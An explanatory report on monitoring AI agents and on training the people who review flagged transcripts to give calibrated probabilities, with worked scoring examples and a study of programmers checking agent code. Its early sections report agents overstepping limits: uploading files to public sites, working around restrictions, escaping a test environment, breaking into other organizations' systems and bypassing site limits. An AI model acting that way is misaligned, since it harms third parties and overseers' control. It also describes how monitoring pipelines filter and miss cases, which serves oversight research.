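# Training Human Reviewers of AI Agents to Report Calibrated Probabilities

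## How people review the actions of AI agents

Reviewers of AI agents read records of the agents' actions and judge whether the agents misbehaved. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or using websites, and the companies that build agents use them for their own programming and research. Reviewers usually answer yes or no when asked whether a case looks suspicious. Calibration training, which some forecasters and intelligence analysts already receive, would teach them to give a probability instead, so that about 10% of the cases they rate at 10% turn out to involve misbehavior. Whether reviewers can learn this, and how it would improve oversight, depends a good deal on what the work involves and how little of the agents' activity people review.

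### From an action to an escalation

Every review starts with a transcript, a record of what someone asked an agent to do, what the agent did and, where available, the reasoning it wrote along the way. Transcripts often contain many actions. An agent repairing a program, for example, will open files, run commands, read error messages and try again. The written reasoning can help reviewers judge whether a command that broke a rule was a mistake or deliberate. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

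Suppose an engineer asks an agent to move some test results to a second machine. The usual connection fails, so the agent uploads the files to a public file-sharing site, and the second machine downloads them from there. Later, a monitor model reads the transcript. This is an AI model that picks out transcripts for people to review. It compares the upload with the engineer's request and gives the transcript a score and a short explanation. If the score is high enough, the transcript gets a flag, a yes-or-no mark that the case is suspicious, and joins a queue for human review.

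A reviewer then opens the case and checks whether the engineer allowed outside websites, whether the files were confidential, and whether the agent's reasoning mentions a rule against uploads. The reviewer can close the case as harmless or escalate it, which means sending it on for a fuller investigation that takes more work. In that investigation, someone questions the engineer, takes the files down, and looks for other agents that did the same thing.

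*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, describes the same sequence. The monitoring is "offline" because the monitor and the reviewer look at actions that have already happened, so the reviewer can limit the damage from the upload but can't stop it. Faster systems run alongside this one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after several security incidents. An automatic classifier detects attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who then judges the case.

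### How much reaches a person

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures for its internal monitoring system. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic and received the full context of each run, including the agent's written reasoning. Over about five months, it processed tens of millions of trajectories (roughly, transcripts of an agent's run at a task). About 1,000 moderate-severity alerts went to people, and no alert reached the highest level. OpenAI sends the more severe cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

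That is roughly seven alerts a day, from fewer than one in 10,000 trajectories. The main problem OpenAI found was that agents were overeager. They worked around restrictions to finish users' tasks, and some tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI reported no sabotage and no sign of agents pursuing their own goals.

The absence of top-level alerts covers only five months of coding work and shouldn't be generalized beyond that. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, models under internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident exposed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. It also showed how quickly the material can exceed what people can read. Outside investigators spent six days on site and had so much material that they had to hand much of the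 analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Anthropic's pipeline has more filtering steps. Anthropic reported in its April 2026 risk update that one of its monitors flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read, and that a second automatic stage dropped 95% of those flags. At those rates, 100,000 monitored items would produce about 1,000 flags, of which 50 would remain after the second stage. Software then summarizes the remaining items and sends the most concerning actions to researchers, who read roughly 50 trajectories a week and escalate when they see a need. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts over five months average nearly as many per week.

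After a case is escalated at Anthropic, staff discuss it and decide how much effort it deserves. They are more likely to assign a full team to a major problem than to a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm. Investigators may reverse the agent's action, search for similar ones, or change the monitoring or training. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not evaluated how well these investigations work, and that they may miss subtle misbehavior when there is no unambiguous evidence of it. Yes-or-no answers are least suitable for such cases, because the evidence supports only a probability between the two.

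Human reviewers can also dismiss some of a monitor's correct flags as false positives, as Anthropic found in 2026. The flags concerned training environments, the practice settings in which a model learns by trial and error, and the dismissals left flawed environments in use for too long. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. This is useful evidence that reviewers err toward seeing no problem, but it concerns environments rather than agents' transcripts, and Anthropic did not say how many errors there were.

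GovAI concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic have not published enough information for outsiders to assess how effective the companies' offline monitoring is. Among other things, it asked companies to publish how many synthetic attacks (transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions) reviewers escalate after receiving them.

### What a flag leaves out

The probabilities in these two flagged cases are invented for illustration. In the first, an agent deleted a folder of backups while freeing disk space. The engineer had told it to clear out old files, the folder's name made it look old, and nothing in the agent's reasoning suggests that it knew it shouldn't delete the folder. A reviewer puts the chance that the agent knowingly went beyond its instructions at 3%. The second case is the upload to the file-sharing site. The agent's reasoning mentions a company rule about outside websites, but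 the wording is ambiguous and the engineer may have granted an exception. The reviewer puts the chance at 60%.

These two cases look identical in a list of flags. But if the reviewer's probabilities are accurate, about 3 of every 100 cases like the deletion involve misbehavior, compared with about 60 of every 100 like the upload. An investigator with time for only one case needs these probabilities to decide which to pursue. A manager needs them to estimate how much misbehavior there is, which is about 63 cases in 200 flags. Asking the reviewer for their own yes-or-no answer doesn't provide this information. If the reviewer answers yes whenever misbehavior seems more likely than not, they will record all 100 cases like the deletion as harmless, including the roughly 3 that involve misbehavior.

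A suspicion probability is a reviewer's stated chance, from 0 to 100%, that a case contains a defined kind of misbehavior. The misbehavior needs a definition because two people can agree on every fact in a transcript and still disagree about whether the agent's actions were "suspicious." A definition such as "the agent knowingly went beyond its instructions" works better because a fuller investigation can at least sometimes settle whether that happened.

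Monitor models produce scores that look like probabilities but may not be. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asks its monitor for a suspicion score, where 0 means certainty that the agent did nothing beyond the user's task and 100 means certainty that it did something the user had not asked for, but the instructions don't define the scores in between. *Back to Basics* (2026) asks its monitor to rate how suspicious the behavior is from 0 to 100, with a reminder that human attention is limited and that the monitor can't flag every conversation. A 40 on that scale could reflect a 40% chance of misbehavior, a near-certain but trivial lapse, or a guess at whether a busy supervisor would want to know. Reviewers who see the score beside a transcript therefore have no good reason to report it as a probability.

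### Probability, severity and confidence

Severity is how much harm a piece of misbehavior does or could do, and it varies independently of probability. If the deleted backups are irreplaceable, even a 3% chance that the agent misbehaved could be enough reason to investigate. Uploading the test results may do no harm even if the agent certainly broke a rule.

Anthropic's disclosures in the autumn of 2026 show companies making the two judgments separately. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, lists four kinds of behavior:

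- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Nobody disputed that Claude had bypassed site limits during Anthropic's internal tests, so the probability that it had was effectively 100%. Anthropic nevertheless judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior significantly less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed in July and September. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, so the company still notified each agency and briefed the White House, and it cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

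Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) applies the same two-part review to more serious incidents, four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security evaluations. Anthropic first judged that the actions were misaligned. It then assessed how bad they were, noting that the models kept to the exercise they had been given, did not coordinate with other agents and never tried to conceal evidence. A reader could dispute the assessment of severity and still agree that the actions were misaligned.

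When a pipeline merges how likely a case is to be a violation with how serious it would be, cases get lost. Anthropic's April update mentions two incidents in which a model inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached the researchers. Anthropic thought this was probably because the pipeline's second stage emphasized high-risk pathways, and said it would want the pipeline to surface such clear violations of what a user intended. When cases are ranked only by "concern", researchers can't tell whether a case ranked low because it was probably innocent or because it was probably minor.

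A reviewer's form could keep the probability of misbehavior distinct from its severity by giving each its own box. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a similar layout. Claude assesses its own conversations for harmful requests and records separately whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how high a priority it has for human review. The method detects misuse by users, not misbehavior by agents, and its priority score may still blend likelihood with harm.

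A reviewer who answers yes or no can also say how confident they are in that answer, and this percentage is easy to mistake for a suspicion probability. The reviewer who gave the deletion 3% would say "no, 97% confident" for the deletion and "yes, 60% confident" for the upload. Sorting the queue by confidence would put the deletion above the upload, even though the reviewer finds the upload more suspicious.

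The two scales also differ in range. A suspicion probability runs from 0 to 100%, but confidence in a yes-or-no answer runs from 50 to 100%, because a reviewer who is less than 50% confident should switch to the other answer. Converting between the scales is simple if the record includes the answer. For a "yes", the suspicion probability equals the confidence, and for a "no", it is 100% minus the confidence. Much research on human judgment asks people for confidence in an answer, so its findings need this conversion before they apply to a reviewer's suspicions.

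### Calibration, discrimination and base rates

A reviewer is calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the outcomes occur. For example, 10% of the cases they rate at 10% turn out to be bad. A single case can't show whether a reviewer is calibrated. If the backup deletion turns out to have been deliberate, the reviewer who said 3% may still have judged well, because about 3 in every 100 cases rated at 3% should turn out to be bad.

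Discrimination is the ability to give bad cases higher probabilities than harmless ones. A reviewer can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa. Suppose 5% of the cases in a queue are bad. A reviewer who gives every case a probability of 5% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide what to investigate. A second reviewer, who gives every bad case 90% and every harmless one 70%, separates the two groups perfectly, but these probabilities average 71%, far above the true rate. A training course could plausibly improve the second reviewer's calibration, but the first needs a different kind of training, in how to read transcripts.

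The 5% in that example is a base rate, the share of cases in a given stream that are bad. This rate can vary greatly between streams. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a security evaluation, and identified three incidents, or one for every 47,000 transcripts. After a fourth turned up in a set that the first scan had missed, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An initial pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, a rate of one for every 120 million transcripts.

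Incidents of this kind were thus more than two thousand times rarer in the wide stream than in the narrow one. A reviewer at the end of a pipeline sees a different rate again, because the monitor has already removed most of the harmless cases. An update to the filter can suddenly change that rate. Even a reviewer who judges transcripts well needs to know which stream they came from to give good probabilities.

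### Evidence from neighboring work

There appears to be no published trial of calibration training for people who review AI agents. The companies' accounts show what reviewers do and roughly how much they see. Neither company has published probabilities from its reviewers, so the accounts don't show whether claims that reviewers considered 60% likely would be true about 60% of the time.

The available evidence comes from people whose work partly resembles that of reviewers. Programmers who check AI-written code read much the same material, but they look for errors, which are far more common than misbehavior and usually easier to confirm. Analysts in security operations centers, who monitor an organization's computers for intrusions, see mostly false alerts, like reviewers, but they generally sort alerts into categories rather than assign each a probability. Laboratory experiments can isolate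 how feedback affects the probabilities people state, but they use simpler tasks and volunteers with little at stake.

Forecasters and intelligence analysts provide the most direct evidence on training, because some have taken calibration courses and others have had their probabilities scored. Forecasters eventually learn whether they were right about an election or a ceasefire, but a reviewer who closes a case as harmless may never find out whether it was.

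## How to tell whether a reviewer's probabilities are right

To check a reviewer's probabilities, you need to know which cases were bad. Suppose a company fully investigates 1,000 transcripts that a reviewer, Ana, has already rated, including the ones she thought harmless. Ana used only three different suspicion probabilities, and the investigators found 24 bad cases.

| Ana's rating | Transcripts | Bad cases | Share that were bad |
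|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 5% | 160 | 8 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 24 | 2.4% |

These invented figures are tidier than any real record would be. Ana is perfectly calibrated, as the first and last columns show.

Two colleagues, Ben and Carl, rated the same transcripts. Ben gave every transcript 2.4%, the base rate, so his ratings were perfectly calibrated but useless for triage. Carl sorted the transcripts into the same three groups as Ana but gave the groups 60%, 20% and 2%. His ratings imply 72 bad cases, three times as many as there were.

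### The calibration curve

A calibration curve is a graph with stated probabilities along the bottom and the observed share of bad cases up the side. A perfectly calibrated reviewer's points all lie on the diagonal. Ana has three points on the diagonal and Ben has one. Carl's points lie below it, because only 30% of the transcripts he rated 60% likely to be bad were bad.

Carl's probabilities are too high throughout. People can also be too extreme, so that their high probabilities are too high and their low ones too low. Stone and Opel (2000) explain in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* that this kind of overconfidence produces a curve that is too flat. The two errors need different corrections. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment in which 300 people judged whether images of blood cells were cancerous, measured the two errors separately.

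Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts with what happened. It rained after only about half of the forecasts that gave a chance of 80% or more. Brier also warned that forecasts can match outcomes well without being useful, because their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster uses each probability. Ben's single point on the diagonal is an extreme example of this problem.

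An ordinary calibration curve, with axes from 0 to 100%, makes reviewers' small probabilities hard to tell apart. Ana's 0.5% and Carl's 2% appear at almost the same point, although Carl's is four times Ana's and the difference affects 800 transcripts. A logarithmic scale makes the gap visible because it spaces 0.5%, 5% and 50% equally.

### The Brier score

The Brier score summarizes a reviewer's record in one number. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and its outcome, where a bad case counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0. Lower scores are better.

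When Ana gives 30% to a transcript that turns out to be bad, the squared difference is (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49. If the transcript is harmless, the squared difference is 0.3², or 0.09. She rated 12 bad and 28 harmless transcripts at 30%, and their squared differences add up to 8.4. Those for the transcripts she rated 5% add up to 7.6, and those for the ones she rated 0.5% add up to 3.98. The total is 19.98, and dividing by her 1,000 transcripts gives a Brier score of 0.0200.

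Ben scores 0.0234 and Carl 0.0274. (Brier's original formula counted both possible outcomes of each case, so scores in some older papers are twice as large.)

Ana's lead over Ben looks small, given that she put half of the bad cases into a group of 40. Carl's score is worse than Ben's, so a company that ranked its reviewers by Brier score alone would prefer Ben, even though Ben told it nothing and Carl's ratings would be far more helpful to an investigator.

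### Why an honest report gets the best expected score

The Brier score has a property that makes it worth keeping despite this. Suppose Ana believes that a transcript has a 30% chance of being bad and is deciding what probability, *r*, to write down. There is a 30% chance that her penalty will be (1 − *r*)² and a 70% chance that it will be *r*². Her expected score is

0.3(1 − *r*)² + 0.7*r*² = (*r* − 0.3)² + 0.21.

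Ana can't change the 0.21. The squared term is zero only if she writes 30%. Writing 50% would raise her expected score to 0.25, and writing 0% would raise it to 0.30. By the same algebra, the expected score for any belief *q* and report *r* is (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper.

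Some natural alternatives to the squared penalty are not strictly proper. If the company used the plain difference between probability and outcome, Ana's expected penalty would be 0.3(1 − *r*) + 0.7*r*, or 0.3 + 0.4*r*, which is lowest when *r* is zero. She would do best to write 0% on all 1,000 transcripts, since she thinks each is more likely harmless than bad. Counting correct yes-or-no answers is proper but not strictly proper. Any report below 50% earns the same credit, so Ana would have no reason to distinguish a 3% case from a 40% one.

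This matters most if a company pays reviewers by their scores, but it also matters in training, where people learn to give whatever answers improve their scores. However, a proper scoring rule does not make anyone accurate. It rewards reviewers for reporting what they believe, and Carl may sincerely believe his 60% even if it is wrong.

### Three parts of the score

The allowance for uncertainty in that formula, *q*(1 − *q*), also helps to explain why Carl scored worse than Ben. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

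Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Statisticians usually call the first part "reliability", which is confusing because a lower value is better. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows how to find all three parts by comparing scores. We first replace each of the reviewer's probabilities with the share of cases given that probability that turned out to be bad. For Carl, 60% becomes 30%, 20% becomes 5% and 2% becomes 0.5%, which are exactly Ana's ratings. The improvement in his score, from 0.0274 to 0.0200, is his calibration error.

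Uncertainty is the score for always reporting the base rate. Resolution is how much the corrected ratings improve on that score. Ben's score is 0.0234 and the corrected score is 0.0200, so Carl and Ana both have a resolution of 0.0034.

| Reviewer | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.0034 | 0.0234 | 0.0200 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.0234 | 0.0234 |
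| Carl | 0.0074 | 0.0034 | 0.0234 | 0.0274 |

Carl scored worse than Ben because Carl's calibration error is larger than his resolution, but his problem is easier to fix than Ben's. Zhu and Ebert's guide to checking weather forecasts explains that statistical correction can always remove calibration error in principle, but can't improve resolution. A company with enough of Carl's past cases could change his 60% estimates to 30% and his 20% estimates to 5%. No formula could rank Ben's cases from his estimates, because they are all the same.

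The uncertainty part is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It is 0.0234 when 2.4% of cases are bad and 0.25 when half are, so raw Brier scores from different streams are not comparable. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from an intelligence unit in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014) and got 0.074, nearly four times Ana's score. The analysts were still much better than Ana at telling events from non-events. Their resolution was 76% of the uncertainty (0.182 out of 0.240), while hers is 15%. Ana's score is lower because most of her cases were harmless and easy to rate near zero.

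Dividing by the uncertainty in this way makes scores easier to compare, but Gneiting and Raftery note that measures of percentage improvement over a reference forecast are generally improper, meaning that a reviewer can sometimes expect a better score by reporting a probability they don't believe. They add that for the Brier score this advantage becomes negligible as the number of cases grows. Scores are directly comparable only when reviewers have rated exactly the same cases, as Ana, Ben and Carl did.

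### The ROC curve

Resolution depends on how much the share of bad cases varies between ratings, but not on whether higher ratings go with more bad cases. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge who is always exactly wrong has the highest possible resolution. For example, a reviewer who rated every bad case 0% and every harmless one 100% would get the maximum resolution score.

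The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") measures discrimination, including whether bad cases get higher probabilities than harmless ones. Each point on the curve corresponds to a threshold, the probability above which a case is escalated. The vertical axis shows the share of bad cases caught, and the horizontal axis shows the share of harmless cases escalated. For Ana, escalating only the cases she rated 30% catches 12 of the 24 bad cases, or 50%, and includes 28 of the 976 harmless ones, or 3%. Lowering the threshold to add the cases she rated 5% catches 83% of the bad cases and includes 18% of the harmless ones. Escalating everything includes 100% of both. Her curve joins these points.

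Hanley and McNeil (1982) showed in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that the area under the curve, or AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In their example, one reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale, and the AUC was 0.893.

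Ana's ratings give 24 × 976, or 23,424, such pairs. Each of the 12 bad cases she rated 30% is rated higher than 948 harmless ones and the same as 28. Counting the other two groups the same way brings the total to 20,112 points, so her AUC is 20,112 / 23,424, or 0.86. Carl's is also 0.86, because doubling or quadrupling the ratings doesn't change their order. Ben's is 0.5.

An AUC of 0.86 can still leave investigators with mostly harmless cases. If they open every case that Ana rated 5% or more, 180 of the 200 will be harmless. Hanley and McNeil state that the AUC doesn't account for the real mix of bad and harmless cases or for how serious each kind of mistake is relative to the other. Deciding how to use a limited investigation budget on these transcripts therefore requires a separate calculation.

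### When a reviewer says 0%

Suppose Ana rounds 0.5% down to 0% on those 800 transcripts. Four of them contained misbehavior that she has now called impossible, but her Brier score rises only from 0.01998 to 0.02000.

The logarithmic score responds very differently. In its penalty form, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reviewer gave to what actually happened. The penalty for a bad case is 1.2 if the reviewer said 30%, 3.0 at 5%, 5.3 at 0.5%, and infinite at 0%. Ana's average penalty is 0.081 with her original ratings, compared with 0.113 for Ben, but hers becomes infinite after the rounding. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, like the Brier score, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters.

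*The problem with the Brier score* argues that this difference is decisive for rare events. Suppose 0.5% of a group of cases involve misbehavior, and one reviewer rates every case 1.5% while another rates every case 0%. The Brier score adds an expected penalty equal to the squared difference between the reviewer's rating and the true rate, which is 0.0001 for the first reviewer and 0.000025 for the second. The reviewer who ruled out misbehavior therefore gets a better score than the one who was too high by one percentage point. The paper concludes that the Brier score encourages people to report zero or nearly zero too often.

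Whether that is a defect depends on which decisions the probabilities will inform. Gneiting and Raftery describe how every proper score for yes-or-no events amounts to a weighted average over possible decision thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 100% equally, so only 2% of its weight falls on thresholds below 2%. The logarithmic score weights a threshold of 1% about 25 times as heavily as one of 50%. A company that would escalate a case at 1% because the possible harm is severe should care about errors near 1%, which barely affect the Brier score.

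*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) takes a similar view of alarm systems, tentatively favoring the logarithmic score if overconfidence could lead to deaths. The comparison with reviewers is fair mathematically, since both cases involve rare events and false reassurance.

The logarithmic score is awkward to use on people, though. If a reviewer answers 0% even once for a case that turns out to be bad, their average is infinite forever. An investigator who wrongly labels a harmless case as bad can do nearly as much damage to a careful reviewer's record. A company could make 0.1% the lowest option on the form, which would cap the penalty for a missed bad case at 6.9. It could also report both scores, using the Brier score for the overall record and the logarithmic score to find reviewers who dismiss cases too confidently.

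### Why small probabilities are hard to check

Ana's 800 low-rated transcripts contained four bad cases, exactly as she predicted, but this is weak evidence that her 0.5% estimate is right. If the true rate is 0.5%, about one batch of 800 in seven will contain either at most one bad case or at least eight. Finding four is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.14% to 1.3%, so her estimate could be more than double the true rate or less than half of it.

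To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *m* at 95% confidence, the company needs 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*² resolved cases (those whose true outcome it knows). For a rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, that is about 1,500 cases. The table applies this standard formula to several rates, with the margin set to half of each rate.

| Rate to confirm | Margin | Resolved cases needed | Bad cases expected among them |
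|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | ±15 points | 36 | 11 |
| 5% | ±2.5 points | 290 | 15 |
| 1% | ±0.5 points | 1,500 | 15 |
| 0.5% | ±0.25 points | 3,100 | 15 |
| 0.1% | ±0.05 points | 15,400 | 15 |

Confirming a low rate to this rough standard always takes about 15 bad cases. As the last column shows, the rarer they are, the more harmless transcripts someone has to investigate to find them. Even if none of 300 resolved cases is bad, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

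Medical statisticians have the same problem when they test models that predict illness. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk on the studies' calibration curves ranged from about 0 to 30%. Each study had about 43 bad outcomes, far more than a reviewer would see in 100 transcripts.

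The rules of thumb in that field are at least 100 bad outcomes to estimate an AUC and 200 to draw a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues consider such rules too crude and prefer calculations for each setting, but the rules give a sense of scale. At Ana's base rate, getting 200 bad outcomes would require more than 8,300 resolved transcripts, which would take over three years at the Anthropic researchers' pace of roughly 50 a week.

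These calculations also assume the cases are independent. If one faulty instruction caused all four of Ana's misses, they are effectively one miss, and the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

The outcomes may be hard to obtain however long the company waits. If it investigates only the cases that Ana rated 5% or more, it will never learn about the four bad ones among the rest, and collecting more data this way won't test her 0.5%. The company also has to investigate a random sample of the cases that look harmless. Some investigations will end without an answer. Mandel and Barnes excluded about 20% of the numeric forecasts they collected because the outcome was ambiguous. When they put these back with partial outcomes, such as 0.5 for "unknown", the Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.090. Agents' intentions are probably harder to establish than most geopolitical events, so a company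 should decide how to score unresolved cases before it knows whose records they would affect.

### One reviewer or a pooled group

A thousand resolved transcripts can show that a reviewer's probabilities are far too high, but they may give only a rough estimate of the reviewer's AUC. Carl's ratings imply 72 bad cases and the investigators found 24, a gap too large to be due to chance. For Ana's AUC, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a 95% range of roughly 0.76 to 0.95, which is wide mainly because she saw only 24 bad cases. That is precise enough to distinguish her from Ben but not from a colleague with an AUC of 0.80.

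Few reviewers will have a thousand resolved cases. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites earlier work that says estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgments, and it collected 100 to 120 per person. But half of the blood cells in its study were cancerous, whereas 100 transcripts with a base rate of 2.4% would contain only two or three bad cases.

Small samples also make well-calibrated reviewers look miscalibrated. Chance moves the observed shares away from the stated probabilities, and because the gaps are squared, they can't cancel out. With 100 transcripts divided in Ana's proportions, a perfectly calibrated reviewer would show an average calibration error of about 0.0026, three-quarters of Ana's resolution, falling to 0.0003 with 1,000 transcripts. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) describes corrections that remove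 most of this bias, though they can produce impossible values, such as a negative calibration error.

Analysts need to group reviewers' ratings into much narrower bins at the low end than the blood-cell experiment used. That experiment sorted each person's answers into five equal bins, which suits a task where answers range across the whole scale. For Ana, the bin from 0 to 20% would contain 960 of 1,000 transcripts and combine her 5% and 0.5% ratings.

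Pooling reviewers' ratings is the only realistic way to check the lowest probabilities. If ten reviewers like Ana each rated 1,000 different transcripts, the company would have 8,000 cases rated 0.5% and could confirm the rate to within about 0.15 percentage points. Having all ten rate the same 1,000 transcripts would help much less, because those transcripts would still include only 24 bad cases.

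A calibration curve pooled across reviewers can look right even when no individual reviewer is well calibrated. Suppose all the reviewers rate some transcripts 5% likely to be bad, but 2% of those transcripts are bad for half of the reviewers and 8% are bad for the other half. If both halves give that rating equally often, the pooled rate is exactly 5%. Differences like this are plausible, since some people in the blood-cell experiment spread their answers almost evenly across the scale, while others kept to a few highly certain values.

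The experiment handled this with a multilevel model, which estimates an average for the group and lets individuals vary around it. Such a model would keep its estimate for a reviewer with 50 resolved cases close to the group's average, and let its estimate for one with 2,000 move further away. A company could then tell a new reviewer how the team's 1% ratings have turned out, long before it had enough cases to say anything reliable about that reviewer's own.

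## How confident people are when they check AI agents' work

People who check an AI's work are often about as confident when they miss an error as when they judge correctly. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 recorded both confidence and accuracy, mostly among programmers. Nearly all used rating scales instead of probabilities, so they can show whether people were more confident when they were right, but usually not whether their confidence was calibrated.

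### Thirty-six programmers and an unreliable agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it or ask the agent about it. To finish a task, they had to get the code through a set of automatic checks. The researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

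The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task and visibly failed the checks on another. On the third, it contained a silent defect, a mistake that the checks didn't catch. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a member's total. A participant could find the mistake by reading the code closely or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have produced a total of zero.

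After each task, participants rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that their finished solution met every requirement. There were 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, and participants resolved only 28 of them. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 they missed.

Participants were barely more confident when they succeeded. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 for the silent defects they resolved and 4.12 for those they missed. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Confidence didn't follow difficulty closely either. Participants resolved 8% of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest, but mean confidence ranged only from 3.83 to 4.50 across the six tasks. Beginners resolved 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but beginners were not correspondingly less confident.

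These figures show poor discrimination, but they don't show how overconfident people were, because the 34 out of 43 covers only failures. On 143 tasks, the agent's first version either was correct or had a silent defect. If participants left the correct code correct, 100 of those 143 finished solutions were right, or 70%. Someone who gave every solution a 70% chance of being right would have been perfectly calibrated, like Ben in the previous section, even though they gave 70% to all 43 failures. A rating of 4 out of 5 could easily mean 70%, but it could also mean 95%, and participants couldn't specify which on this scale.

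Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and these ratings were more informative. They averaged 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But the ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checks, not for comparing different people. Participants who generally rated themselves highly did not reliably spend more time or run more tests than others.

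Time on task differed even more, at 10.8 minutes for resolved defects and 5.8 for missed ones. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repairs, and people who found a defect may have concluded afterwards that they had been thorough. Even so, a company could reasonably ask its reviewers whether they checked a case more or less closely than usual, since the answer might be a better sign of a missed problem than their confidence is.

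### Where the checking failed

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, tests and edits to trace how far each of the 71 attempts got.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the automatic checks | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the defect | 11 | 19 |
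| Resolved it | 9 | 17 |

Participants resolved one more defect in each round by other routes, such as reading the code directly.

Participants relied on the automatic checks alone in only six of the 43 misses. In 23, they added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, they tested a sensible risk unrelated to the defect. In the remaining nine, the evidence was available, but participants misread it in five cases and recognized the defect but failed to fix it in four.

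A reviewer of transcripts could fail in the same ways. For example, a reviewer checking the agent that uploaded test results to a public file-sharing site might make only a generic check, such as asking a monitor model whether the transcript looks fine, without specifically checking whether the engineer had allowed outside websites. That reviewer should not be very sure of the answer, and calibration training might teach them that. It wouldn't teach them to look for the engineer's permission, which is a matter of discrimination.

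The comparison has limits. These participants were looking for programming errors in code they would hand over as their own, and their confidence was in their final solution. A reviewer judges what someone else's agent did, and often what it knew when it did it, which is harder to determine than whether a refund reduces a total. Participants also had more reason to be suspicious than most reviewers, because four of their six tasks started with defective code. But little depended on the result, and one participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort.

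### What the feedback changed

Between rounds, participants saw the results for their first three solutions. They then resolved 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. Mean confidence on these tasks barely changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

Participants got better at interpreting what they found in the second round, though they did not check more often. When an attempt produced evidence of the defect, they recognized the defect in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. After allowing for differences between tasks, the researchers found significant gains in recognizing and resolving defects, but not in the earlier stages.

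The study can't establish that feedback improves performance or that it leaves confidence unchanged. Every participant got the feedback, so there is no comparison group for estimating how much they would have improved from practice alone. Some may simply have learned to expect hidden defects. One participant who failed a task in the first round said, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions."

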